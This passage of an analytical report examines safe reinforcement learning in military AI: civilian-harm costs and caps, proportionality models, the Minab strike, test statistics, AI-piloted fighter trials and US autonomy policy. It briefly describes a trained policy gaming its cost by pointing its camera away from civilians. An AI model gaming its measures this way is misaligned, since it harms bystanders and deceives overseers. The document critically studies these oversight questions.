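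A penalty for civilian harm rewards the software for reducing that harm at every level, which suits the duty of precaution. It also lets the value of a target outweigh the risk to civilians. Suppose a policy gains 1 point for killing an enemy and loses 10 for killing a civilian. Firing at an unidentified person then raises the expected score whenever the chance that the person is a civilian is below one in eleven. This threshold rises with the value of the suspected target, so if killing the enemy earned 2 points, it would be one in six.

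### Penalties and caps in a video game

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compares these treatments directly in a set of non-military test environments built on the video game Doom. In the "Collateral Damage" task, the software stands still for up to a minute and fires rockets at hostile creatures while neutral ones wander nearby. Each hostile creature it kills earns one point, and each neutral one adds 1 to the cost.

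| Treatment of neutral creatures | Hostile killed, easiest level | Neutral killed, easiest level | Hostile killed, hardest level | Neutral killed, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 79 | 41 | 35 | 84 |
| Penalty | 69 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Capped cost | 43 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The last row shows results for the method that Tomilin and colleagues consider arguably the most effective. The other three methods designed to stay within the limit averaged about 3 to 7 neutral deaths at these two levels.

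With the penalty, the software still killed 24 neutral creatures per game on the easiest level. On the hardest level it killed about one, but it hardly hit any enemies. With the cap, it killed about five neutral creatures on both levels, so the cap's effect was more predictable, as Ramirez and colleagues would expect.

But the designers built every task so that the software could always avoid causing deaths, including these five. It had no incentive to avoid them because they were within the limit. A human planner under a duty of precaution could not accept those deaths if a feasible alternative would harm fewer people.

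### Can a CMDP encode proportionality?

Suppose a CMDP caps civilian deaths at an average of 0.1 per run. A policy that harms nobody in 99 runs and kills ten civilians in the hundredth meets the cap. Legally, the hundredth attack would be judged by itself. The average doesn't show whether the attacker had reason to expect the ten deaths, or whether they were excessive relative to the military advantage.

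A limit on expected civilian deaths in each attack removes the averaging. However, a limit of two would allow an attack on an almost worthless trench that was expected to kill two civilians, but prohibit one expected to kill three even if it would destroy a missile about to hit a crowded station. A lawyer might well reverse both decisions, because proportionality doesn't set a fixed number of permitted deaths.

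The designer could include military advantage in the cost. Suppose the cost of an attack is the expected number of deaths minus the points of military advantage, and the average cost must not exceed zero. One attack brings 10 points of advantage and is expected to kill nobody, so its cost is −10. Another brings 1 point and is expected to kill five people, so its cost is 4. The average is −3, so the pair satisfies the constraint. The advantage from the first attack offsets the harm from the second, which the law does not allow.

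A stricter version works better. It sets the cost to 1 for any attack whose expected harm is too great for its expected advantage, and to 0 otherwise, and the policy may never incur a cost. Wachi and colleagues list this form of constraint, in which a threshold applies at every step. A CMDP can therefore encode a proportionality rule if somebody has already written the rule and can estimate the harm and advantage of each attack.

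*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes distinction and proportionality as fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore difficult to turn into constraints. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, and better optimisation does not remove the difficulty.

Even a perfect proportionality constraint would leave out precaution. Suppose one plan has a mission value of 8.1 and is expected to kill two people, while another has a value of 8.0 and is expected to kill nobody. If both satisfy the constraint, the software selects the first for a gain of 0.1. A penalty of more than 0.05 points per expected death would reverse the choice. A model meant to reflect all three duties would therefore need forbidden targets, a limit on expected harm from each attack, and a penalty for harm within that limit.

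### Training software to judge proportionality

For *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (2026), Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, trained software to label attacks as proportional or disproportional. The software does not choose or carry out the attacks.

The software labels each attack using four inputs: the severity of civilian injuries, the severity of civilian deaths, whether the attack damages objects, and the size of the military advantage. The inputs can combine in 54 ways. The software gains 10 points when its label matches rules written in advance and loses 10 when it does not. In a second version, the injuries include psychological harm.

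Maathuis compared PPO with SARSA, an older algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each choice has proved in each case:

| Algorithm | Correct labels, physical harm only | Correct labels, psychological harm included |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 44% | 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |

SARSA did worse than random guessing between the two labels, which would be right half the time on average. In the first version, it mislabelled more than half of the disproportional attacks, the error that would endanger civilians. The reward deducts the same 10 points for wrongly approving an attack as for wrongly rejecting one.

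SARSA's reported reward also conflicts with its accuracy. At 44 per cent accuracy, it should lose 1.2 points per judgement on average, but the paper reports a total reward of about +48 per episode. The two figures can't describe the same policy on the same mix of cases. The low accuracy may therefore reflect a fault in the program or the test, so it is weak evidence about what SARSA can do.

PPO's perfect score shows that it reproduced the rules for all 54 cases. The paper reports no test on cases kept out of training, so the score does not show whether PPO could handle new ones. It also does not show that the rules are right, because an answer that followed a mistaken rule would still count as correct. Maathuis acknowledges possible overfitting, in which software learns its training examples but performs poorly on new ones, and suggests adding variables and data.

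The software takes the harm estimates as inputs. Before it can label an attack, a person or another program has to determine that the attack will cause, say, medium injuries and high military advantage, and most of the legal judgement has been made by then. Maathuis lists incomplete and uncertain damage assessments as a subject for future work.

The design has an advantage over an average cap because it judges each attack separately and compares harm with military advantage. It could serve as a safety filter for another program's plans if someone could supply reliable estimates.

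### A simulated planning team

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) studies how a person and an AI system might assess proportionality together. It uses a system dynamics simulation rather than RL. In the simulation, equations describe how quantities such as trust and workload change over time.

In the scenario, a cyberattack is to disable the air defences of a coastal city for an hour so that crewed aircraft can get through. It might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values, including 0.40 for the person's trust in the AI, 0.25 for their shared understanding of the situation and 0.35 for uncertainty. The AI's authority begins at 0.20 and changes according to this equation:

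> change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, the last two terms cancel out, since each equals 0.0875. The remaining term is 0.18, so the AI gains authority.

For roughly the first half hour, the person and the AI learned from each other and the proportionality score stayed slightly positive. Then trust collapsed, the AI lost its authority and the score turned negative, leaving it positive for only 44 per cent of the mission window. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a failure to meet the legal standard, so the team has to delay, replan or abandon the attack. They conclude that a lawful balance is possible but fragile when uncertainty is high.

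The cause of the collapse makes this conclusion less persuasive. Military advantage in the model depends partly on the AI's authority, so it dropped sharply when the planners stopped trusting the AI. Expected harm to civilians stayed high but did not cause the collapse. In a real operation, disabling the air defences would be worth about the same however much the planners trusted their software. The law also has no test based on how much of the planning period has a positive score.

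The simulation illustrates how a team might become more cautious under uncertainty, but it provides no evidence about how many people the attack would harm, because the simulated harm comes from the model's equations and settings. Maathuis and Cools leave a collateral-damage estimator, a program that would predict harm to civilians, to future work.

### People missing from the data

Even a strict limit on civilian deaths protects only the people who appear in the software's data.

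The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates the danger. US Central Command was using Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform Maven, which is not an RL system. According to US media reports relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

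Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. The causes of the Minab strike remain in dispute. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, as of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and AI's role was unresolved. It also reports that a UN mission put the number of deaths at 157.

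A CMDP that capped civilian deaths at zero but relied on the outdated classification would have counted no children at the site, so the attack would have satisfied the constraint.

### The case for using AI to protect civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) argue in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that AI could prevent such mistakes. They base their case on CNA's studies of real incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They put the number of incidents at several thousand in some passages and about 2,000 in another. Even 2,000 incidents are a much broader base of evidence than a simulated village.

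Lewis and Ilachinski found that when US forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, about half the time they had mistaken the civilians for the target. The forces had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a real military target. When civilians did die near a real target, the attackers usually had not anticipated it. Some of these civilians were inside buildings, and others walked or drove into the area after the planners had estimated the likely harm.

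More precise weapons do not help when the target is the wrong one. Lewis and Ilachinski instead propose software that would warn operators when:

- people move into the area around a target
- recent images differ from those behind the original estimate of civilian harm
- surveillance may have lost a vehicle and begun following a different one
- a red cross, red crescent or other protected symbol is visible.

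Some Central Command staff reportedly believed Maven was doing something close to this comparison of old and new images. Since the Minab strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software might catch an error such as an overlooked change in a building's use, provided that it has current images and somebody has set it up to check for such changes.

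There is also evidence that studying past mistakes saves lives. After CNA's analysis led to new rules for air strikes and checkpoints in Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year. That improvement came from changes in human procedures, so it is more direct evidence for the diagnosis than for the proposed software.

All the treatments of civilians in RL models share a weakness. If the software mistakes a civilian for an enemy, the death counts as a success and earns a reward. It does not count towards the cap on civilian deaths or trigger the penalty. Lowering the cap would not help, because the misidentification happens before the software calculates civilian harm.

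To bring the benefits that Lewis and Ilachinski describe, an RL system would need up-to-date information about everyone near the target, including people it could not identify, and the ability to wait, look again or call off the attack. The models in the military papers mostly lack these features. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew flew to a different vantage point, saw that the two were children and did not fire. Software that must assign every weapon to a target, like Nam and Hyung's tank model, does not have that option.

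During training, the cost would have to include people the simulated sensors missed or misidentified. This is possible because the simulator contains everyone's true position and identity. If the cost covered only the civilians the policy had detected, a policy that controlled its own camera could lower its cost by pointing the camera away from civilians.

The harm estimates would also need checking against the results of real attacks. Lewis and Ilachinski report that militaries do not calibrate their collateral damage models this way. A policy trained on estimates that are consistently too low would keep estimated harm within its limit while actual harm exceeded it.

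Testers would then have to include bystanders and report clearly what happened to them. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for the ethical performance of autonomous systems, with a drone that searches for military equipment as the example. It makes the task harder by varying the number of bystanders and conditions such as the weather. But a failed check drops out of the main score. In the paper's worked example, part of the score rises from 30 to 80 after the system fails the easier of two checks, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Someone looking only at the score could mistake a failure to protect bystanders for an improvement.

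Lewis and Ilachinski are uncertain whether armed forces will pursue these uses. They write that they do not see militaries seeking to field capabilities for their value in reducing civilian harm.

### Limits applied outside the model

Weapons in service may have safeguards for civilians even if a sample of papers doesn't mention civilians. Many of the papers describe prototypes that have only run in simulators. In a fielded system, people may remove hospitals from the target list before the software receives it, a separate program may estimate collateral damage, and a commander may have to approve the attack.

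US forces have used a limit of this kind, called the non-combatant casualty value, on the number of civilian deaths they expect from a strike. A strike above the limit needed higher approval, up to the defence secretary or the president. Drinkall, drawing on earlier research into leaked documents and testimony, gives limits of 30 for Iraq in 2003 and 35 for Afghanistan in 2008.

This limit applies to each strike, so harmless strikes can't offset a deadly one. Drinkall stresses that it is "not a legal standard". A strike expected to kill 29 people might be excessive if the target is minor, even though it would have been below the threshold used in Iraq.

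Under a 2023 US directive, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also allow an appropriate degree of human judgement about using force. How well this protects civilians depends on what the people making those judgements know and how long they have to decide. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

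## What tests and flight trials establish

Anyone who has to approve a weapon or overrule its software needs to know how often the software goes wrong. For most of the policies in the military papers, the only evidence comes from simulation. After training, the researchers run the policy in situations that the simulator generates and count how often it succeeds or breaks a rule. They can use these counts to estimate how the policy performs in that simulator, but the estimate may not hold for a real aircraft. A few organisations have begun to explore whether it does, using fighter jets.

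### What 50 runs can show

In Yue and colleagues' strike study, two of the algorithms each succeeded in 48 of 50 runs, or 96 per cent, but a somewhat better or worse policy could easily produce the same count. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate this uncertainty, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 87 to 99 per cent for the true success rate, so the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 1 per cent or as high as 13 per cent.

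A perfect record also leaves room for failures. If a policy breaks a rule in a share p of all runs, the chance that 50 independent runs contain no violation is:

> (1 − p)⁵⁰

A policy that breaks the rule in about 5.8 per cent of runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing a 50-run test without a violation. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, which gives 6 per cent for 50 runs and 0.3 per cent for 1,000.

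Safety engineers often work with much lower failure rates. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the safety integrity levels, which grade safety functions by the probability that they fail when needed. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function meets the loosest requirement of each level.

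| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Failure-free trials required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Fifty runs without a failure would be enough only for level 1, and only if every run required the safety function to act. If a drone comes near a hazard in just ten of the 50, the other 40 provide little evidence that it can avoid one. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent.

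A limit on average cost can be even harder to confirm. Training often leaves a constrained policy right at its limit, because using the whole allowance usually earns more reward. Suppose the limit is 3 and the policy's cost averages 3.0 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true average is about 2.4 to 3.6, so the test results don't show whether the policy meets the limit.

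Researchers can fix much of this cheaply by running more simulations. Palmas used 500 simulated attacks and Selmonaj and colleagues used 1,000 battles, but even 30,000 runs would destroy no aircraft. The runs must all test the same finished policy, because retraining the algorithm from a different random start produces a different policy, which may fail in different situations.

### What more runs can't show

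Running more simulated flights gives a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors. If the equations for Rastgoftar's hypersonic vehicle incorrectly predict how a real one responds at some speed, 30,000 simulated flights will all contain the same error. A formal guarantee uses a proof instead of sampling, but the proof relies on the same equations.

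If the simulator always gives the policy a target's correct location and identity, no number of runs will show how the policy behaves when its map is outdated.

Scripted opponents make average results misleading. The average weights each situation by how often the simulator produces it, whereas a real enemy looks for situations that the policy handles badly. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of random layouts might fail most of the time against an opponent who has learned to recreate one of those layouts. The enemy may even want the policy to harm the wrong people. In a June 2026 letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was guarding against foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

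If the simulator has no bystanders, running more trials cannot show whether the policy avoids harming them.

### Learned agents in a real F-16

The best-known attempt to move from simulation to real aircraft is the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. At the end of its simulated dogfighting contest in 2020, an AI agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot. In December 2022 the programme put agents in control of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base. Official accounts describe these as machine learning agents, a category that includes RL.

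In the first flights, the aircraft was real but its opponents and weapons were simulated. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran a parallel programme on the same aircraft, the two teams made 12 flights that month within real airspace boundaries. The programme manager, quoted in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Finding such differences is a good reason to fly, because more simulation with the same model would not have exposed them.

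In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the jets would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second.

The Defense Department was fairly specific about what the agents had to respect. Its update, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), divides the rules into two groups:

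- The "safety requirements" included staying within the flight envelope and avoiding collisions with other aircraft and the ground.
- The "ethical requirements" included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

The safety rules protected the aircraft, the people in them and anyone on the ground whom a crash might have hit. Rules on where the aircraft could fire appeared under ethics, although requiring a clear avenue of fire might well save a friendly pilot or a bystander. Together, the two sets of rules covered much more than the strike study's limit on radar exposure.

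The X-62A also carried safety pilots who could independently switch off the AI. They never had to do so during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). DARPA also said that the AI broke none of the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

This record is encouraging, but it is hard to derive a failure rate from it. Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights did not test one fixed program 21 times. Even if they had, 21 flights without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of about 13 per cent per flight. The statement about the pilots' switch covers only the dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory also credits a "safety trip system" with letting engineers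 update agents and fly them again within hours, but does not report how often it tripped. Readers could learn a lot about the agents from that count, because a good back-up system can keep an aircraft safe even when the agent flying it is poor.

The trials established that a team could fly a real fighter with learned agents, at close quarters with another fighter, under close supervision and without an accident. The official accounts describe no tests with live weapons, no civilian aircraft for the agent to recognise and no flights without a safety pilot. Officials also withheld the number of dogfights the AI won. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no pathway yet to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

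The last omission matters most for the planned fleet of autonomous combat drones. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, has said that the programme's successes contributed to the decision to go ahead with the fleet. DefenseScoop also quotes him as saying that a person can supervise an AI in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". The trials' record depends partly on having a safety pilot aboard. The drones won't have one, and by Kendall's account a remote operator who stepped in would be too slow.

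### The Gripen E over the Baltic

The 2025 flights of the Swedish Gripen E are a clearer case of RL. The German defence company Helsing trained its agent, Centaur, by self-play, in which an agent improves by fighting versions of itself. Helsing (2025) says this training provided decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. By comparison, Saab (2025), which makes the aircraft, announced three real flights between 28 May and 3 June.

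Centaur manoeuvred the jet in combat beyond visual range, where pilots detect each other with sensors, and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight it faced a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distance, speed and relative angle, and sometimes cut off the data from command and control to test how well Centaur performed without it. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the air-to-air weapons were simulated.

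Humans had a larger role than in the American trials, at least over weapons, because the agent could only recommend a shot. Helsing also states that the safety pilot could take back control at any time, and ZME Science reports that the pilot did not need to. Three flights without an intervention are statistically compatible with the pilot needing to intervene in as many as 63 per cent of flights, so they are evidence that the system works in the air but do not measure its reliability. The companies planned further flights that year.

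Saab uses the word "safety" when it says the Gripen E can take new software quickly without disregarding its safety requirements. It also says the aircraft can fly outside military test ranges with the AI on board. Both statements are about operating the aircraft safely, not about choosing targets.

Target choice is a particular worry beyond visual range because the pilot can't check by eye what the sensors have found. In these flights, the pilot knew that the opponent was another Gripen. Neither company reports adding an airliner to the scenario or having Centaur give a wrong cue to see whether the pilot would reject it. The pilot's final decision may be a good safeguard, but these flights did not test it in a difficult case.

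### System safety and unintended engagements

The US military has official terms for the harms that such trials leave out. Its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, does not distinguish between soldiers and bystanders when it defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or occupational illness, damage equipment or property, or harm the environment.

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E and is meant to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

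| Term | Harm it covers | Harm it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in MIL-STD-882 | Accidental harm to people, equipment, property and the environment | Harm that the attacker intends |
| Unintended engagement in Directive 3000.09 | Force against the wrong target, and excessive collateral damage | Accidents that involve no use of force, and collateral damage within the permitted level |
| Cost in Yue and colleagues' strike study | Time within range of three enemy radar sites | Everything else |

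The two official terms leave gaps, but together they cover far more than most of the cost functions in the papers. Some of those cost functions would also be classified differently under the official terms. For example, a limit on radar exposure fits better under survivability, which the directive mentions separately from system safety.

The standard also differs from a CMDP in the aim it sets for designers, which Khlaaf and Myers West quote as "eliminating hazards, where possible", and minimising the risk from those that remain. A policy that caused all the harm a CMDP permits could satisfy its constraint and still fall short of that aim.

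Several of the directive's requirements address the gaps in simulated tests:

- Testing must show that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" in realistic conditions, which a scripted opponent can't establish.
- A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator. A policy that has to assign every weapon could do neither.
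- A substantial change to the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon can require a new senior review, so approval for one version does not automatically cover a retrained one.

The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but doesn't itself set an acceptable failure rate. It doesn't cover unarmed drones such as Fu and Yang's reconnaissance aircraft, and some supervised systems that defend bases against attack don't need the special senior review.

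On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be current. In the letter, Gallego asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. A new definition of an unintended engagement could change the answer even if the weapons stayed the same.

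### Does the AI field's use of "safety" weaken assurance?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering without following its methods. Traditionally, society decides how much risk it will accept from a technology, and engineers must then show that a particular system stays within that limit. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure the risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

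A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that one system in one setting meets its limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the term for something looser. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, the safety case helps to set the target, whereas traditionally the target comes first and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that defence officials will recognise the term and approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety", and that companies will end up deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

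Their argument concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Only part of it applies to RL, including their point about who sets the limit. In the strike study, the cost threshold was one of the researchers' own simulation settings, though it looks like an accepted level of risk. An official used to MIL-STD-882 might also take "safe" to mean that someone had looked for every hazard, when the researchers had limited only one.

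Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about general benchmarks applies less well to RL policies, because researchers usually train a policy for one task and test it on that task. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also has a numerical limit, which they find missing from the companies' frameworks. They would not object to every limit on drone losses, since their definition of safety includes military assets as well as people and the environment.

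They are less clear about whether safety covers harm that a system causes by doing what its designers intended. One passage excludes such harm and another includes it. This hardly matters for a power station, but for a weapon it determines whether the analysis includes the people the weapon is meant to kill and those expected to die beside them.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold because, they argue, AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This makes it less reassuring that the X-62A's agents followed the pilots' training rules, since rules that guard against pilots' usual mistakes may miss an agent's. Still, compliance with specific rules in a specific aircraft is closer to what traditional assurance requires than a score on a general benchmark.

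A reasonable defense of simulation papers is that they report early research and are not assurance cases. No one has to accept a weapon because its software met a cost limit in 50 simulated runs. Under the 2023 directive, most new autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, and all of them need realistic testing. If every prototype needed a full hazard analysis first, much of the research that might make later systems safer would never start.

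That defence works for a paper that claims only to have reduced a stated cost in a stated simulator. It works less well for a paper that claims to guarantee safety, as Yue and colleagues' does, because a guarantee needs an assurance case. Whether such wording has misled anyone is a separate question. Khlaaf and Myers West draw their examples from work on foundation models, such as that of a Pentagon task force that evaluated general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice. The danger they describe is plausible for RL but less well documented.

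The AI Now Institute sees a strong case for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence can support sufficient assurances. If "uses" means only operational use, the moratorium could still allow simulation and supervised test flights, which would have to provide some of the missing evidence. The flights would need to include the conditions missing from the X-62A and Gripen accounts, such as the presence of a civilian aircraft that the agent might mistake for its target.

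## How safe reinforcement learning methods reach weapons research

Khlaaf and Myers West worry about AI companies borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering. Weapons researchers who use safe RL borrow algorithms as well as vocabulary. Two of the groups described earlier, Yue and colleagues in their strike study and the team behind the pursuit system *MSMAR-RL*, cite the civilian research they built on, so readers can compare what the safety term protected in that research with what it protects in the weapons research.

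### From a walking robot to a strike mission

The algorithm that Yue and colleagues adapted, SAC-Lagrangian, first trained a small four-legged robot. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues wanted the 7-kilogram Minitaur to learn to walk on a real floor with almost no help. An earlier project, *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), had taught a robot to walk, but people had to keep resetting it between attempts. The 2018 paper named the lack of a "safety layer" as one of the two most critical remaining problems, because the team could not train bigger robots without one.

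The danger was falling. Repeated falls can damage the motors, and each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt before it. Ha and colleagues therefore limited how far the robot's body could tilt, to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. At each step, the software calculates a margin:

> the smaller of (15° − forward or backward tilt) and (30° − sideways tilt)

The average margin over many runs must not fall below zero, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit. The limit protects the robot and the researchers' time. It doesn't cover people, but a robot of that size falling onto a mattress poses little danger to anyone.

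On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in an hour and a half, and in two of three training runs nobody had to intervene. In simulation, the constrained version fell about 40 times during training, compared with more than 100 without a safety term. A fixed penalty did even better when the researchers had found the best value for it. With the multiplier, nobody had to search for that value, which on a real robot would mean training it repeatedly and risking damage each time. Avoiding that search matters less in a simulator such as Yue and colleagues', where a bad penalty wastes only computing time.

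Yue and colleagues kept the algorithm but replaced the limit on tilt with one on time spent in radar range. They took the mission from military research, a 2019 study in a South Korean aerospace journal of how crewed and uncrewed aircraft could attack air defences together. Both limits protect the machine. The limit on tilt kept Minitaur, a walking robot, from falling, while the limit on radar exposure protects strike drones from people defending themselves against an attack.

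### People in the motive, objects in the benchmark

Yue and colleagues cite Ray and colleagues for the goal of their constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ray and colleagues begin their paper by discussing harm to people. They write that robots working with humans should never injure them while learning. Their other examples include damage to power grids, false answers to medical questions and recommendations of extremist content.

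Five kinds of element can incur a cost in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym environments: hazardous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. None of them represents a person. A researcher could treat a gremlin as a pedestrian, but Ray and colleagues describe it only as a moving object to avoid. This is a reasonable simplification for comparing algorithms, since an algorithm that can't keep a simulated robot away from a block is unlikely to keep a real robot away from a child. But it means that the cost function already left out people when Yue and colleagues adapted it.

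Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym for reuse. Users can choose the task, the constraints and what the robot observes, and can supply their own robot. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, builds on Safety Gym and two other software packages, and was also meant to be extended. Yue and colleagues built their own small simulator and don't mention using Safety Gym's code, so their citation is evidence of a shared definition but not of shared software.

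Yue and colleagues adopted much the same way of testing as Ray and colleagues, who recommend tracking reward and cost throughout training and rank every policy that breaks the cost limit below every policy that keeps it. Yue and colleagues plot both, with a line marking the cost threshold. Two of the algorithms they compare, PPO and CPO, also appear in Ray and colleagues' earlier benchmark.

That ranking rule places SAC-Lagrangian above plain SAC in the strike simulation because plain SAC exceeded the limit on radar exposure, even though it completed slightly more missions. The rule would put people's safety ahead of the task if the limit were on injuries, but here it prioritizes concealment from radar.

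### From a surgical robot to a pursuit drone

*MSMAR-RL* takes its pair of policies, one for the task and one for escaping danger, from *Recovery RL*, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020). *Recovery RL* opens with the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot knocks the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before it can go on learning. Safety here covers the robot, the objects around it and, as with Minitaur, the time that training takes.

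To teach the software when to switch to the recovery policy, the researchers gave it examples of violations, some of which they produced by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research. The robot had to move the tip of an arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. No patient was involved. The researchers say safe learning matters on this robot because it is expensive and its arms are delicate.

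Their main score is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 19 successes and 1 violation. The score is sensible when a violation is a toppled block, but extra successes could not make up for extra injuries in the same way. *MSMAR-RL* instead reports success and safety separately.

The *MSMAR-RL* team describes its work as the first use of recovery RL in high-speed pursuit. The recovery policy still protects the moving machine and whatever it might hit, but the task has changed from picking up a block to catching another aircraft.

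In the civilian paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when the robot broke a rule, the recovery policy was usually already in control, which means the software had detected the danger. They proposed using that warning to call a human supervisor. *MSMAR-RL* hands control to the second policy but does not mention calling a supervisor. At combat speeds, a person might have too little time to respond to such a call.

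### Why the transfer is cheap

The move from the walking robot to the strike mission shows which parts a researcher can keep:

| Part | Walking robot | Strike mission |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | SAC | SAC |
| Enforcing the limit | Lagrange multiplier | Lagrange multiplier, with damping |
| Reward | Moving in the chosen direction | Approaching the missile battery and completing a task |
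| Cost | Tilting too far | Time within radar range |
| Limit | 15° and 30° of tilt | A total cost of 3 |
| Testing | A real robot, plus simulation | Simulation only |

Specialists took years to develop what is in the first two rows, while Yue and colleagues' cost function fits on one line. The contents of those two rows carry over almost unchanged because the algorithm receives only numbers. It does the same calculations whether a cost of 1 means that a robot has touched a vase or that a radar can detect a drone.

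Neither group had to invent a way of learning under a constraint, but both had to adapt existing methods, for example through the damping in the strike study and the earlier warnings in *MSMAR-RL*.

In principle, a designer could put civilian harm into the cost function just as easily, but the simulator would need more work. Yue and colleagues' simulator already tracks each drone's position, so checking whether a drone is inside a radar circle takes one comparison of distances. To calculate a cost for civilian harm, it would also have to simulate civilians and their movements and estimate what a missile would do to them. Safe reinforcement learning methods are therefore easier to apply to harms that the simulator can already measure, and in a simulator built around an attack these tend to be harms to the attacker.

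The evidence for the original method does not carry over to military uses. Minitaur's falls provide some evidence of how well the multiplier limits tilting on a mattress, but almost none of how well it limits radar exposure. Both robotics teams supported the word "safe" with tests on physical machines, whereas the strike and pursuit papers use the word but report only simulations.

Ray and colleagues had hoped that designers could reuse a cost function from one task to the next. The strike study instead reused the optimiser on a new task, without the original cost function.

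### Movement in the other direction

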